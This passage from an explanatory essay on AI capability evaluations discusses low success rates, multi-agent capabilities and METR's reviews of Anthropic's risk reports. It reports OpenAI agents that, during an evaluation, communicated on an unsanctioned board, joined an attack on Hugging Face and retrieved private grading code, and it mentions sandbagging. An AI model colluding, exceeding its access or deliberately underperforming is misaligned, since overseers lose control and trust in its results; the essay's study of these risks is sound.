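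Abilities far below the 50% line can be dangerous too. A model that succeeds at a cyberattack once in 100 tries would score very poorly on it, but with 300 independent tries it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender may need to stop every attempt, so a success rate well above 50% may still be too low for defense.

Comparing a model with one person also doesn't measure what many copies of it can do together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI also reported that on July 19 five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading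 code.

Comparing one of those agents with one security engineer would not have measured what hundreds of agents could do by sharing discoveries. The nearest human equivalent is an organization, and no benchmark has a baseline for a 700-person team. Ngo's (t, n)-AGI at least allows comparisons with groups. Even if we knew what the copies could do, we would not know whether they would cooperate against the rules, which is a question of propensity.

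### When a lack of ability is enough

Ability tests can support a safety argument without any evidence about propensity, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if it would try. METR has relied on this argument more than once. When it reviewed the February report on Opus 4.6, it said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus had automated any key field of research, indicated that the model wasn't capable enough.

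METR reached a similar judgment in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

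Human comparisons can help show that a model lacks the abilities needed for a dangerous plan. If a model fails at research that a competent graduate student could do, even after testers have tried hard to elicit its best performance, it probably could not run a secret research program alone. But the tests have to cover the abilities that the plan requires. A model can be worse than an entry-level researcher overall and still be better than nearly anyone at breaking into computers. Testers also have to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and consider what many copies of the model could do.

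Such an argument also stops holding as models improve. If a danger begins at eight times a model's current time horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months, a new model will reach it in about 11 months. The company would then need good evidence about its models' propensities or its safeguards, and METR's October review found that Anthropic did not yet have enough evidence about either to base its case on.
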